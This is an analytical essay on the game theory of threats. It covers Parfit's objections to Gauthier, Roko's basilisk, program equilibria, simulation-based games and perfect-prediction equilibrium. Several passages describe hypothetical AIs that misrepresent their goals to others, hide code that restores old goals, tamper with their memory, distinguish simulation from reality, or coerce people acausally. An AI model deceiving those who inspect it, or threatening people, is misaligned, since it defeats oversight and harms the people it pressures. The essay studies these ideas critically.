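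Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would lose the agent more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. If Bob would lose 1,000 by punishing the twentieth person, he could not sincerely include that threat in his policy, because the most he could have gained from the other 19 is 95. An agent without a doomsday machine therefore could not sincerely make the threat that such a machine would carry out.

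On both of Gauthier's views, the reason to punish comes from an intention the agent formed earlier. If Bob comes into existence only after Alice has chosen, he has no earlier intention to honour, so neither view gives him a reason to punish her. Policy-selecting theories don't have this restriction, because an agent who follows one can ask which rule would have been best even if he hadn't adopted it beforehand.

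### Parfit's objection

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he unlocks his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless, and prepares to leave.

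Taking the drug was clearly sensible. But while it lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do nothing to persuade the robber, who already knows what the drug does. Parfit argues that Gauthier would have to call them rational because they result from a disposition that benefits the man. It seems far more natural to call them bad side effects of a state worth being in.

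Another of Parfit's examples, aimed mainly at Gauthier's earlier writings, also raises a problem for threat policies. Two people are alone on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim makes himself disposed to ignore all threats, and this once saves his life. Then, just as rescuers land on the beach, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. If past benefits could justify acting on the disposition, the victim should keep the coconut and die. Parfit sees no reason why he should still act on a disposition that has become disastrous. One can likewise ask why Bob should punish the twentieth person if his only reason is that the policy worked on the first nineteen.

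Gauthier also argued that people do better if they accept his account of rationality. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would be worth having but still false. Gauthier answers in *Assure and Threaten* that actions have no independent standard comparable to truth for beliefs. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, and an act is rational if such deliberation supports it. This weakens the comparison with false beliefs, but it doesn't make burning the manuscripts seem any more rational.

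It often doesn't matter to Alice who is right. If Bob is disposed to punish her, she does better to help, even if punishing her would be irrational. Parfit accepts that people can acquire such dispositions, if necessary through indirect methods such as drugs or hypnosis. The dispute matters when Alice knows only that Bob is rational and says he will punish her. On Gauthier's earlier view, that could be enough to make the threat credible. On Parfit's view, and on Gauthier's later view of a single threat, she would need evidence that Bob has bound or altered himself.

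### An AI that alters its own goals

An artificial agent might be able to alter itself more easily than a person can. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an AI could add a term to its utility function, a numerical description of what it wants, that favours revenge even when revenge would set back its other goals. The AI could then reveal the change to an opponent to deter an attack. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) builds on this suggestion.

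Suppose Bob changes his goals before Alice chooses, so that punishing a refusal is worth 2 more to him. By his new goals, punishing her gives him 1 and sparing her gives him 0, so he would want to punish her if she refused. If Alice knows this when she chooses, she helps. Bob then gets 5 by his old goals, compared with 0 if he had left them unchanged.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its own goals. The AI expects the change to serve its present goals, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would probably leave its goals unchanged, because it would have little to gain from influencing other agents.

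The third condition is hard to meet. Bob would do better still if Alice wrongly believed that he had changed, since he would get her help without ever having to give anything up for revenge. So she would want evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might show others its code or rewrite it so that its goals are easier to read. A group of AIs could also agree to use a program that inspects their code and reports only their goals. An AI's behaviour might reveal its goals too, though the AI could accept some loss in order to act misleadingly.

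Even if Alice could confirm that Bob now wants revenge, she would need to know that his desire will last. He might have hidden a virus near his code that will restore his old goals after she has chosen. The altered Bob would not want his old goals back, so he would have a reason to search for such a virus. But he might not remember planting it, because his earlier self could have tampered with his memory.

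Bob might also deliberately change his goals again. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants paperclips and agrees to care equally about thumbtacks in order to win an ally. A powerful third AI then threatens war unless both allies come to hate paperclips. They agree, because by their current goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AI ends up opposing what it originally wanted, although each change seemed worthwhile at the time. It could have guarded against this by giving itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by its original goals. Alice would likewise have to check what could persuade Bob to give up his desire for revenge.

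The paper supports these claims with stories and simple games but doesn't offer a tested method for reading an AI's goals. It mostly describes a hypothetical AI with a definite utility function that others could examine. Current language models learn their behaviour from data and contain no separate utility function for Alice to examine.

If Bob doesn't exist until after Alice has chosen, she has no code to inspect when she decides. He also can't win her help by giving himself a desire for revenge, because she will already have chosen. Alice could fear him only if she could work out, before he existed, that he would punish her anyway.

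## Roko's argument: threats through knowledge of each other's reasoning

Roko thought some people alive today could work out what a future AI would do to them. In his post of 23 July 2010, he argued that this knowledge would give the AI a reason to threaten them, even though the AI didn't exist yet.

Roko was describing a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko wrote that such an AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. His argument can be set out in five steps.

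1. A benevolent superintelligent AI would want to have been created sooner, because it could have started helping people sooner.
2. It would reason acausally. It would choose the best general policy, counting the policy's effect on everyone who predicts it, including people who lived before it.
3. Some people alive today think about such an AI in enough detail that what they expect it to do depends on what it really would do.
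4. These people would help more if they expected it to punish them for not helping.
5. So a policy of punishing those who knew and did not help would bring the AI into existence sooner, and the AI would adopt it.

According to the third step, the AI would leave most people alone. A threat can't influence someone who has never thought of it, so punishing that person would achieve nothing. Roko claimed that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about his argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its reasoning. Reading the post would therefore put the reader in danger, which is why people called it a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

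The fifth step also needs an assumption about the AI's values, since a benevolent agent would presumably count the suffering of the people it punished. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian", because the AI would accept harm to a few people for a much larger benefit to everyone else.

Roko was attacking Yudkowsky's proposal for a safe AI, not trying to raise money. He used Yudkowsky's own decision theory to conclude that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian on behalf of humanity's extrapolated values, because it would end up harming the people it was meant to serve. Yudkowsky replied, as quoted in RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, that the probability of a friendly AI torturing people for not helping it exist is about zero. If he expected a particular design to do that, he would build a different one. This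 is a good reply to Roko's conclusion, but it doesn't address threats from an agent that is less benevolent or has less careful builders.

### Alice and Bob with shared source code

LessWrong's article on the basilisk gives a simpler version of the argument without the benevolent AI. Alice lives before Bob, and each knows the other's source code. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice can read this in his code before he exists. If she is certain that he will exist, she has the same reason to pay him as if he already existed.

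So far Bob has been only a machine with a fixed rule. It is harder to say whether a Bob who makes decisions would punish Alice. If he follows causal decision theory, he won't, because once she has declined, punishing her gains him nothing. Alice can see this in his code too, so she declines and both get 0.

A Bob who follows updateless decision theory, or Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, may reason differently. When Alice works out what he will do, she in effect runs a copy of his reasoning. If that reasoning leads him to punish refusals, she expects punishment and helps; otherwise she expects to be spared and declines. Bob therefore compares 5 with 0 and chooses the policy of punishing. He treats his decision as settling what Alice expected of him, much as a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem treats her choice as settling what the predictor foresaw.

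The usual defence of this kind of reasoning is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies. The copies face the same options and reason identically, so each knows that the other will do whatever it does. Either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Alice and Bob are not in this position, because they have different options and want different things. If Alice's model of Bob is perfect, she knows what he will do, but that does not determine whether she will give in.

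Suppose Alice would decline even if she foresaw the punishment. Then the punishing policy gives Bob −1 and the sparing policy gives him 0, so an acausal Bob spares her, as a causal one would. The threat therefore requires Bob to know how Alice responds to threats, as well as Alice to know how Bob makes them. LessWrong's article notes that nobody has formally shown that agents following any of these decision theories give in to blackmail. Whether Alice should adopt a rule of refusing is a separate question, but Roko's fourth step assumes that she hasn't.

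### How the ban made the argument famous

Roko mentioned in the discussion that one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot and writing that thinking in enough detail about superintelligences that might blackmail you is the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. He then deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years.

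The ban drew attention to the argument but left almost nobody able to explain it. A few months later an anonymous editor added it to RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, and inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that people on LessWrong believed it. According to LessWrong, RationalWiki's editors also thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme, when he was criticising it. RationalWiki's account remained the main source on the incident for several years. In 2014 the magazine Slate ran an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

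Probably few LessWrong users ever accepted the argument. Commenters generally rejected it at the time, and the outside accounts that say otherwise cite no evidence except the ban. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post from 2015, puts much of the blame for the myth on the site's own moderation. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's scenario obviously wrong but feared that some variant might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. He also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

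### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists had studied players who can read each other's code long before Roko's post, in work going back to the 1980s. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its standard form, building on the observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

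In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explains the idea with a simple prisoner's dilemma. Each player can either add 1 to their own payoff or add 3 to the other player's. Both would normally take the 1, though they could have had 3 each. If both instead submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, the programs match and both players get 3. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other's program then defects. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

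Tennenholtz proved that this trick works very generally. His result is a folk theorem, which is what game theorists call a theorem showing that a large range of outcomes can be equilibria. Payoffs can result from an equilibrium of the program game if and only if they meet two conditions. The players must be able to produce them by choosing their strategies independently, with or without randomising. Each player must also get at least their minimax payoff, which is the most they can get when the other player has picked the strategy that hurts them most. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes Tennenholtz's programs as "loop-free", so they always finish running.

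### What the theorem implies for the basic game

To apply this, suppose Alice's program either helps or declines, and Bob's program either punishes her for declining or never punishes. The worst Bob can do to Alice is commit to punishing her if she declines. Her best response is to help, so her minimax payoff is −2. The worst Alice can do to Bob is decline. His best response is not to punish her, so his minimax payoff is 0.

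The theorem therefore allows (0, 0), where Alice declines and Bob spares her, and (−2, 5), where the threat works. It also allows every point on the line between them, because Alice's program can help with any probability. The table shows programs that produce three of these equilibria.

| Alice's program | Bob's program | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Always declines | Never punishes | 0, 0 |
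| Helps half the time if Bob's program is the one in this row; otherwise declines | Never punishes if Alice's program is the one in this row; otherwise punishes a refusal | −1, 2.5 |
| Helps if Bob's program would punish a refusal; otherwise declines | Punishes any refusal | −2, 5 |

In the middle row, Alice and Bob both do better by keeping their current programs. Alice could switch to a program that never helps, but Bob's program would then punish her, so she could get at most −2 by switching. If Bob switched, Alice's program would decline and he would get at most 0.

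The first and last outcomes were already Nash equilibria of the basic game, so shared source code only adds more equilibria, some of which are worse for both players than others. For example, the theorem allows programs under which Alice helps half the time and Bob punishes one refusal in ten. Alice then gets −1.5 and Bob gets 2.45, and both would prefer the middle row. Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often treat folk theorems as good news, but that he has very mixed feelings about them because they mean almost anything can happen, including many very bad outcomes.

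This is a problem for Roko's argument. If Alice and Bob could read each other perfectly, the threat might work, it might fail, or they might settle on something in between. The theorem gives no reason to expect any one of these outcomes over the others.

A program game also assumes commitment, which Roko had to prove. Once Bob has submitted a program that punishes refusals, he cannot reconsider. This is the commitment from the previous section, except that Alice can now commit herself at the same time. Oesterheld makes a related point that the programs in the prisoner's dilemma only do what their code says, rather than work out what is best for them. The people who submit the programs make the rational choice. In Roko's story, nobody can submit the AI's program while Alice is choosing hers.

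### What programs need in order to cooperate

The programs in these equilibria are fragile. If two people write the same rule but one adds an extra space, the programs no longer match and both defect. Oesterheld notes that the problem is worst when people write their programs independently and perhaps at different times, which is the situation of an earlier and a later agent who cannot talk to each other.

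One remedy is to have each program look for a proof about what the other will do. A program might cooperate if it can prove that the other cooperates, and defect otherwise. When two such programs meet, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Extra spaces in their code no longer matter. But by the same reasoning, if both programs looked for a proof of defection and defected when they found it, both would defect, so the programmers still have to aim at the right outcome. It may also be impossible in practice to prove anything about an opaque program such as a large neural network.

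Another remedy is for each program to simulate the other, but if both always did this, the simulations would never end. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after 19 simulations on average, the chain reaches a program that cooperates outright, and all the programs before it then cooperate too.

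*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this method to more players and more outcomes. Its programs can produce any payoffs in which every player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. In the basic game, this includes the compromise at (−1, 2.5) but neither end of the line. At the end where the threat works completely, for example, Alice gets −2, which she could have secured anyway. Both end points are still equilibria, but much simpler programs produce them.

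The result requires the players' programs to draw on the same sequence of random numbers and use it in the same way. Cooper and colleagues show that without this, simulation cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. A player can then deviate at random, and the others may fail to catch it because they simulated her with different random numbers. The programs must also store the results of earlier simulations, or their expected running time can be infinite. Finally, a simulated program must not be able to detect that it is being simulated.

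### When only one player can simulate the other

In Roko's story, Alice has to predict Bob, but Bob can look up what Alice did. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games with a similar imbalance, in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do.

Simulation often helps both players. In the main example, an investor could hire a company's AI to manage $100,000. If the AI is honest, the two sides share a profit of $50,000, but the company could have told it to steal everything. Without simulation, the investor doesn't hire the AI. If she can simulate it for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats only 7% of the time and she gains $16,250 on average.

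But simulation can also hurt the player who uses it, even if it is free and voluntary. In another of their games, the row player gets 2 when simulation is impossible. If she can simulate the other player for free, the game has a second equilibrium in which he chooses an action he would otherwise avoid, because he expects her to see it and adapt. In that equilibrium, she gets 1 and his payoff rises from 1 to 2.

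The same thing can happen to Alice. Suppose somebody pays her a small amount to simulate Bob, so that she always does so and then chooses her best response. She helps if she sees that he plans to punish refusals, and declines if she sees that he plans to spare her. Bob therefore plans to punish, and gets 5. Simulating Bob leaves Alice 2 worse off, unless the payment makes up for it.

Being able to simulate Bob can hurt her without helping him, even when simulating lowers her payoff too much for her to do it often. If each simulation lowers her payoff by 0.8, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates him one time in six and otherwise declines without looking, while he plans to punish one time in ten. She gets −1 on average, and he gets 0.

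If Alice's modelling of Bob is the only thing that makes a threat worthwhile for him, she shouldn't model him. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2010. He later asked why anyone would go to great lengths to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats, assuming a human even could.

These results don't show that Bob would punish Alice. In this model, his plan is fixed when Alice simulates it, and he can't revise it after she declines. If he could, an accurate simulation of a causal Bob would show him sparing her. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulation is perfectly reliable. They acknowledge that the simulated player might hand over fake code or change the code after sharing it, and that a capable AI might learn to tell a simulation from reality.

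### Whether an AI would reason acausally

Roko's second step assumes that an advanced AI would use an acausal decision theory. The most direct evidence comes from asking language models about problems like Newcomb's. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) tested models from several companies on questions with uncontroversial answers and on questions that decision theorists dispute. The models' answers to the disputed questions varied considerably, and models that did better on the uncontroversial ones tended to favour evidential decision theory more. This is some evidence against assuming that capable AIs will be causal decision theorists. But newer models have replaced the ones tested, and answers to written puzzles may not predict how an AI would act when something was at stake. A preference for one box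 also does not imply a willingness to punish, since an evidential Bob who has already seen Alice decline still has no reason to punish her.

### Why Bob would rather bluff

Yudkowsky's other objections from 2014 apply even if Bob does reason acausally. The first is that Bob would most like Alice to believe the threat without his having to carry it out. Similarly, the best outcome for a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma is that the other player cooperates because she believes he will cooperate if and only if she does, but he defects.

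Let *x* be the chance that Alice helps if Bob would punish her for refusing, and *y* the chance that she helps if he is bluffing. A real threat is worth 5*x* − (1 − *x*) = 6*x* − 1 to Bob, and a bluff is worth 5*y* because he never carries out the punishment.

If Alice can't tell a real threat from a bluff, *x* and *y* are equal, and bluffing is better for Bob by 1 − *x*. For example, if she helps half the time in either case, he gets 2 from a real threat and 2.5 from a bluff. The real threat does as well as the bluff only if she is certain to help, in which case he never has to punish her. So an acausal Bob has a reason to punish only if Alice's chance of helping depends on whether he really would. The table shows how much it must depend on this.

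| Alice's chance of helping if Bob really would punish | A real threat beats bluffing only if her chance of helping a bluffer is below |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 16% or less | No level is low enough |

The last row matters for Roko's version, which demanded all of people's disposable income. If fewer than one in six people who knew about the AI complied, it would lose more by punishing the rest than it gained from the help, even if the threat caused all of that help.

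If Alice realises that Bob would rather bluff, she has less reason to help. She helps only if she thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%. Believing that some future agent wants to frighten her isn't enough reason to help, since a bluffer would want that just as much.

### What a person could know about a future agent

Yudkowsky's second objection is that nobody knows enough to get into Alice's position. According to LessWrong, timeless decision theory lets two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if both follow it and this is common knowledge between them. This condition is hard to meet even when both players want to cooperate. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail, even deliberately.

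The source-code version hides this difficulty because it gives Alice the code. Nobody has written the code for Roko's AI, so a person who imagines the AI can only guess what it would do. Alice has to guess both its goals and what it would believe about people like her, because whether it punishes depends on how it thinks they respond to threats and how much it thinks they could know about it.

Even two people alive at the same time have trouble getting this sort of knowledge about each other. Oesterheld told Filan that he might have a vague model of how another person's mind works, but he doesn't have its source code and can't run it. He thinks program games fit some institutions better than they fit individual people. A government has a constitution, laws and published commitments, such as a rule against negotiating with terrorists, which others can read as something like its code.

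### Whether a rough model would be enough

A defender of Roko's argument can reply that it doesn't require perfect knowledge, since people predict each other every day without reading anyone's code. Filan suggests that the work on programs that prove things about each other is best seen as a model of agents who have good beliefs about each other, though he says the results may or may not carry over to such agents. Alice may only need to know what type of agent Bob is. If every agent that wants to exist sooner and reasons acausally would punish people who didn't help, she can foresee the punishment without knowing anything else about him.

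The defender can also point out that a superintelligence might lose very little by punishing. In the basic game, Bob loses 1 by punishing Alice. If he lost only 0.01, a real threat would beat a bluff whenever it raised her chance of helping by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A very rough model of Bob might seem good enough to produce that increase.

This is the best case for the argument, and it shows that if Bob loses little by punishing, he doesn't need knowledge as detailed as Yudkowsky requires. But what Alice believes must still be connected to what Bob really does. If there is no connection, *x* equals *y*, and bluffing is better however little Bob would lose by punishing, unless he would lose nothing or Alice is sure to help.

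It is hard to see what would connect Alice's belief to Bob's decision. Suppose Alice believes in the punishment because she read about it on a forum. The post would have been the same if agents like Bob spared people, so her belief gives Bob no information about the consequences of his decision. Her belief would depend on his decision only if she had followed his reasoning correctly, so that she would have reached a different conclusion if he had. LessWrong's readers tried to follow such an agent's reasoning in 2010, and most concluded that it would not punish anyone, while Roko concluded that it might. At least one side was wrong, which suggests that people who think about the argument do not reliably predict what such an agent would do.

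Alice also can't tell from Bob's type whether he is bluffing. An agent that would punish her and one that only wants her to believe it would both want to exist sooner, and both may reason acausally. To tell them apart, she would need the detailed knowledge that the reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

Limited knowledge of each other may also help threats less than the defender hopes. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that players who know less about each other may have fewer equilibria. He mentions work on games in which each player learns only how similar the other is to them. Under some conditions, these games have only good equilibria. But they are about cooperation between similar agents, and a human and a superintelligence may not be similar in any relevant way.

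Rough knowledge of Bob can be enough if it comes from evidence that would have been different had he been harmless. For example, if a state publishes a law requiring retaliation and sets up an agency to carry it out, other states can learn that it would retaliate without understanding how its leaders think. Alice could learn about Bob in the same way if his builders had bound themselves to a punishing design. But then, as with Carol, the threat would come from the builders, and Alice would not need to reason acausally to take it seriously.

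## Games in which earlier players foresee every later move

In a program game, Bob's threat may work or fail even if he and Alice can read each other perfectly. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) offers a different account of perfect foresight, with a single outcome for every game it covers. In the basic game, the outcome is that Alice declines and Bob leaves her alone.

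The players in these games reason like one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Each player assumes that those who moved before her foresaw her choice, and that they would have foreseen a different choice if she were going to make one. She therefore treats their moves as reactions to her choice, although she knows she can't cause anything in the past. Fourny and colleagues compare this to measurements on two entangled photons, whose results depend on each other even though neither causes the other.

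All the players reason this way and know that the others do, so they all know in advance how the game will end. An outcome can't be the one they all foresee if foreseeing it would lead someone to avoid it, just as a time traveller can't kill his grandfather if that would mean he was never born to make the trip.

### How to find the outcome

The method starts at the first move and works forward, using two principles.

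**Preemption.** If a player foresees an outcome and a different move is sure to bring her something better, she will make that move instead. Everyone can therefore rule out the foreseen outcome.

**Rational choice.** If every remaining outcome of one move is better for a player than every remaining outcome of her other moves, she will make that move, and everyone can discard the outcomes of the other moves.

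The players repeat both steps at the next move, and so on until one outcome remains.

The paper's simplest example is the assurance game, in which Peter decides whether to trust Mary. His payoff comes first in each pair.

```
Peter --- walks away ----------------------------> (0, 0)
  |
  +------ trusts Mary ---> Mary --- cooperates --> (1, 1)
                            |
                            +------ cheats ------> (-1, 2)
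```

Mary would cheat because 2 is better than 1. Peter foresees this by backward induction and walks away, so both get 0 when they could have had 1 each.

Mary can't cheat Peter if he has perfect foresight. If he foresaw that she would, he would walk away, because 0 is better than −1, so she would never get the chance. Everyone can therefore rule out that outcome, which leaves Peter a choice between 0 and 1. He trusts Mary, and she cooperates, in effect keeping a promise that nobody enforces.

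The same reasoning applies to longer games. In one, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players alternate between turns in which they can either take the pot, which ends the game, or leave it. By backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar, but with perfect foresight, both players leave the pot until it reaches its full size. If the referee has five dollars, the first player gets all five.

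### What the paper proves

Fourny and colleagues prove that their method leaves exactly one outcome in any finite game where chance plays no part, players can see all earlier moves, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

To see why, suppose two of a player's moves could each still lead to some remaining outcome. The move that cannot lead to the worst of these outcomes for her would guarantee her something better, so she would preempt the worst one. The same argument applies to the worst outcome still remaining, and so on until only one move is left. Her favourite outcome survives this process because no other move can guarantee her anything better, though a later player may still discard it.

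They also prove that the final outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome would be better for both players. Players discard an outcome only when one of them could do better, and that player always prefers the final outcome to the discarded one.

### The threat in the basic game

Fourny and colleagues don't discuss threats, but the basic game meets their conditions, so we can apply their method to it. If Alice foresaw that Bob would punish her for declining, she would help instead, because −2 is better than −10. This rules out the outcome in which she declines and Bob punishes her. She can now get −2 by helping or 0 by declining, so she declines, and Bob leaves her alone.

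Backward induction gives the same result, but only because Bob would lose 1 by punishing Alice. The argument above did not use that loss. Suppose instead that he would enjoy punishing her and gain 1 from it. By backward induction, he would punish a refusal, so she helps. With perfect foresight, she still declines despite this credible threat, and he still leaves her alone, although he would rather punish her and nothing physically prevents him.

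An annex to *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* confirms this. It covers all 18 games in which one player either ends the game or lets the other choose between two outcomes, counting two games as the same if each player ranks the outcomes in the same order in both. The method agrees with backward induction in 15 of them. The other three are the assurance game and two games in which the second player does worse than under backward induction. One of those two has the same order of preferences as the game with a vengeful Bob.

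Alice is safe from the vengeful Bob only because she would have given in to him. If she would lose 20 by helping instead of 2, she would decline even if she foresaw the punishment. Her foresight would then no longer rule it out, and he would punish her. Bob would also punish the original Alice if he could take only 1 from her and would enjoy that too. She would decline to help because she would rather lose 1 than 2.

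A policy-selecting Bob might accept the same link between his choice and Alice's foresight but treat it as a reason to punish refusals, as in the source-code version of Roko's argument. Fourny and colleagues' theory excludes this reasoning because it doesn't include plans for points that the game never reaches, and when a threat works, the game never reaches the point where Bob would punish Alice.

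Bob can still get Alice's help by committing himself before she chooses. Suppose he can either bind himself to punish a refusal or walk away, which gives both of them 0. If he foresaw that she would defy him, he would walk away to avoid losing 1, so the game cannot end with him bound and her refusing. Binding himself therefore gets him 5 and walking away gets him 0, so he binds himself and she helps.

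### The promise version

Now suppose that Bob can't punish Alice but can reward her for helping. If she declines, both get 0. If she helps and he rewards her, she gets 2 and he gets 4. If she helps and he keeps the reward, she gets −2 and he gets 5. By backward induction, she declines because he would keep the reward.

If Bob were going to keep the reward, Alice would have foreseen this and declined to help. This rules out "help, unrewarded", so she chooses between a payoff of 0 for declining and 2 for helping and being rewarded. She therefore helps, and Bob rewards her.

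But Bob gives no more than he has to. If a smaller reward would leave Alice with 1 and him with 4.5, he gives her that instead, because she would still have helped. A reward that would leave her with −1 is too small, because she would have declined to help.

| Game | Backward induction (Alice, Bob) | Perfect foresight (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Basic game, but Bob gains 1 by punishing | −2, 5 | 0, 0 |
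| Promise version | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Threats and promises lead Alice to different choices because foresight rules out her worst outcome in each game. She can safely decline in the threat versions, where that outcome is the punishment, and safely help in the promise version, where it is the broken promise.

### Yudkowsky's "obvious equilibrium"

In his angry 2010 reply to Roko, reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. He acknowledged that nobody had yet proved this formally.

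The table shows the same pattern, derived from explicit assumptions. But Yudkowsky thought a well-designed Alice would commit in advance to resisting blackmail, so she would refuse even if Bob meant his threat. In Fourny and colleagues' theory, Alice would help if she foresaw a punishment worse than helping, and she declines only because she foresees none. The theory therefore supports Yudkowsky's conclusion about these games but not his reason for it.

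### Whether Bob is still free to choose

The standard objection is that Bob can still do as he likes once Alice has moved. In the promise version, she has already helped, and he can get 5 instead of 4 by keeping the reward. Two-boxers reason the same way about Newcomb's problem.

A defender can answer that Bob could have kept the reward, but that Alice would then have foreseen this and declined. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), which extends the theory, describes this as a weaker form of free will, in which people could have acted otherwise but are still predictable. Dupuy argues in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* that statements about future choices can already be true even if those choices are free. If it is already true that Bob will freely reward Alice, she may be able to know it.

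Fourny and colleagues also point out a problem with backward induction. To decide what to do now, players consider what rational people would do at later points in the game, including points that rational people would never reach. If the game reached such a point, it is unclear why anyone should still believe that the others were rational. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker disagreed, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern later showed that the two men had interpreted "if the player were to reach this point" differently.

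This problem does little to answer the objection, though, because Bob moves last and can see that 5 is more than 4 without assuming anything about Alice's rationality. The important question is whether his choice is tied to her foresight. Her help guarantees that he will reward her if she is infallible, but if she is only a good judge of character, she may have misjudged him, and he would gain 1 by keeping the reward.

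Fourny and colleagues reply that players don't have to be perfect predictors, as long as they believe they are. But this makes the result dangerous for Alice to rely on. Suppose she faces the vengeful Bob, who will spare her if he believes they are both perfect predictors and punish her if he doesn't. Declining gives her 0 in the first case and −10 in the second, so she should decline only if she is more than 80% sure he believes it.

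The theory also can't handle chance, so it doesn't cover a game in which luck decides whether Bob will exist. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* extends it to games in which players can't see all earlier moves, but some of these games have no equilibrium of this kind. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) covers players who choose simultaneously but still excludes random events, randomised strategies and ties.

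### Dupuy's account of nuclear deterrence

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the philosopher whose ideas the equilibrium formalises, distinguishes two ways of thinking about time. In "occurring time", the future branches according to what people decide. In "projected time", the future is fixed, and what people do beforehand depends on their foreseeing it. In *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), Dupuy traces the paradoxes of nuclear deterrence to the tension between these two conceptions.

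*On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (Dupuy, 2021) discusses two reasons to doubt that nuclear threats can work. A state that has suffered a first strike would bring about its own annihilation by retaliating, so its threat isn't credible. The state also can't demonstrate that it would retaliate. Criminal punishment deters people partly because they see what happens to those who break the law, but even one failure of nuclear deterrence would be unacceptable.

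Some strategists and philosophers have responded with the theory of "existential deterrence", which holds that nuclear weapons deter simply by existing, whatever anyone threatens or intends. David Lewis, who defended this view, compared it to not tangling with tigers. Dupuy argues that existential deterrence makes sense only if future events are necessary, as they are in projected time. He finds the moral implication appalling, because if the future is already real, a state able to kill a billion people has, in a sense, already killed them.

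Even then, deterrence faces the same obstacle as Bob's threat. If the prospect of nuclear war deters everyone, there is no future nuclear war for anyone to foresee. *mad made world*, an essay in the magazine Inference, argues that deterrence is useless if the fixed future contains a nuclear catastrophe, and irrelevant if it doesn't, because the catastrophe is then impossible. The essay illustrates this with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah mourns the victims of the flood before it comes, hoping that people will help him build an ark and prove him wrong.

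The essay's solution is that the fixed future includes both nuclear war and its absence, with a "residue of uncertainty" about which will happen. The possibility of war deters states from attacking, and the possibility of peace means they aren't bound to destroy each other.

In the basic game, this would mean keeping "decline, punished" as a possibility instead of letting Alice's foresight rule it out. She would then help if she thought the chance of punishment was above 20%. But she would no longer have perfect foresight, and ordinary doubt about what Bob will do would give her the same reason to help whether or not the future was fixed.

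## Refusing every threat as a policy

Alice can also decide in advance never to give in to threats. Unlike an Alice with perfect foresight, she would then decline even if she were certain that Bob would punish her. If he knows her policy, he has no reason to threaten her.

In the table, both players choose their policies. Bob threatens by binding himself in advance, so that punishment follows automatically if Alice refuses. If he doesn't threaten, she doesn't help him, and both get 0.

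| | Bob threatens | Bob does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields to threats** | −2, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice never yields** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

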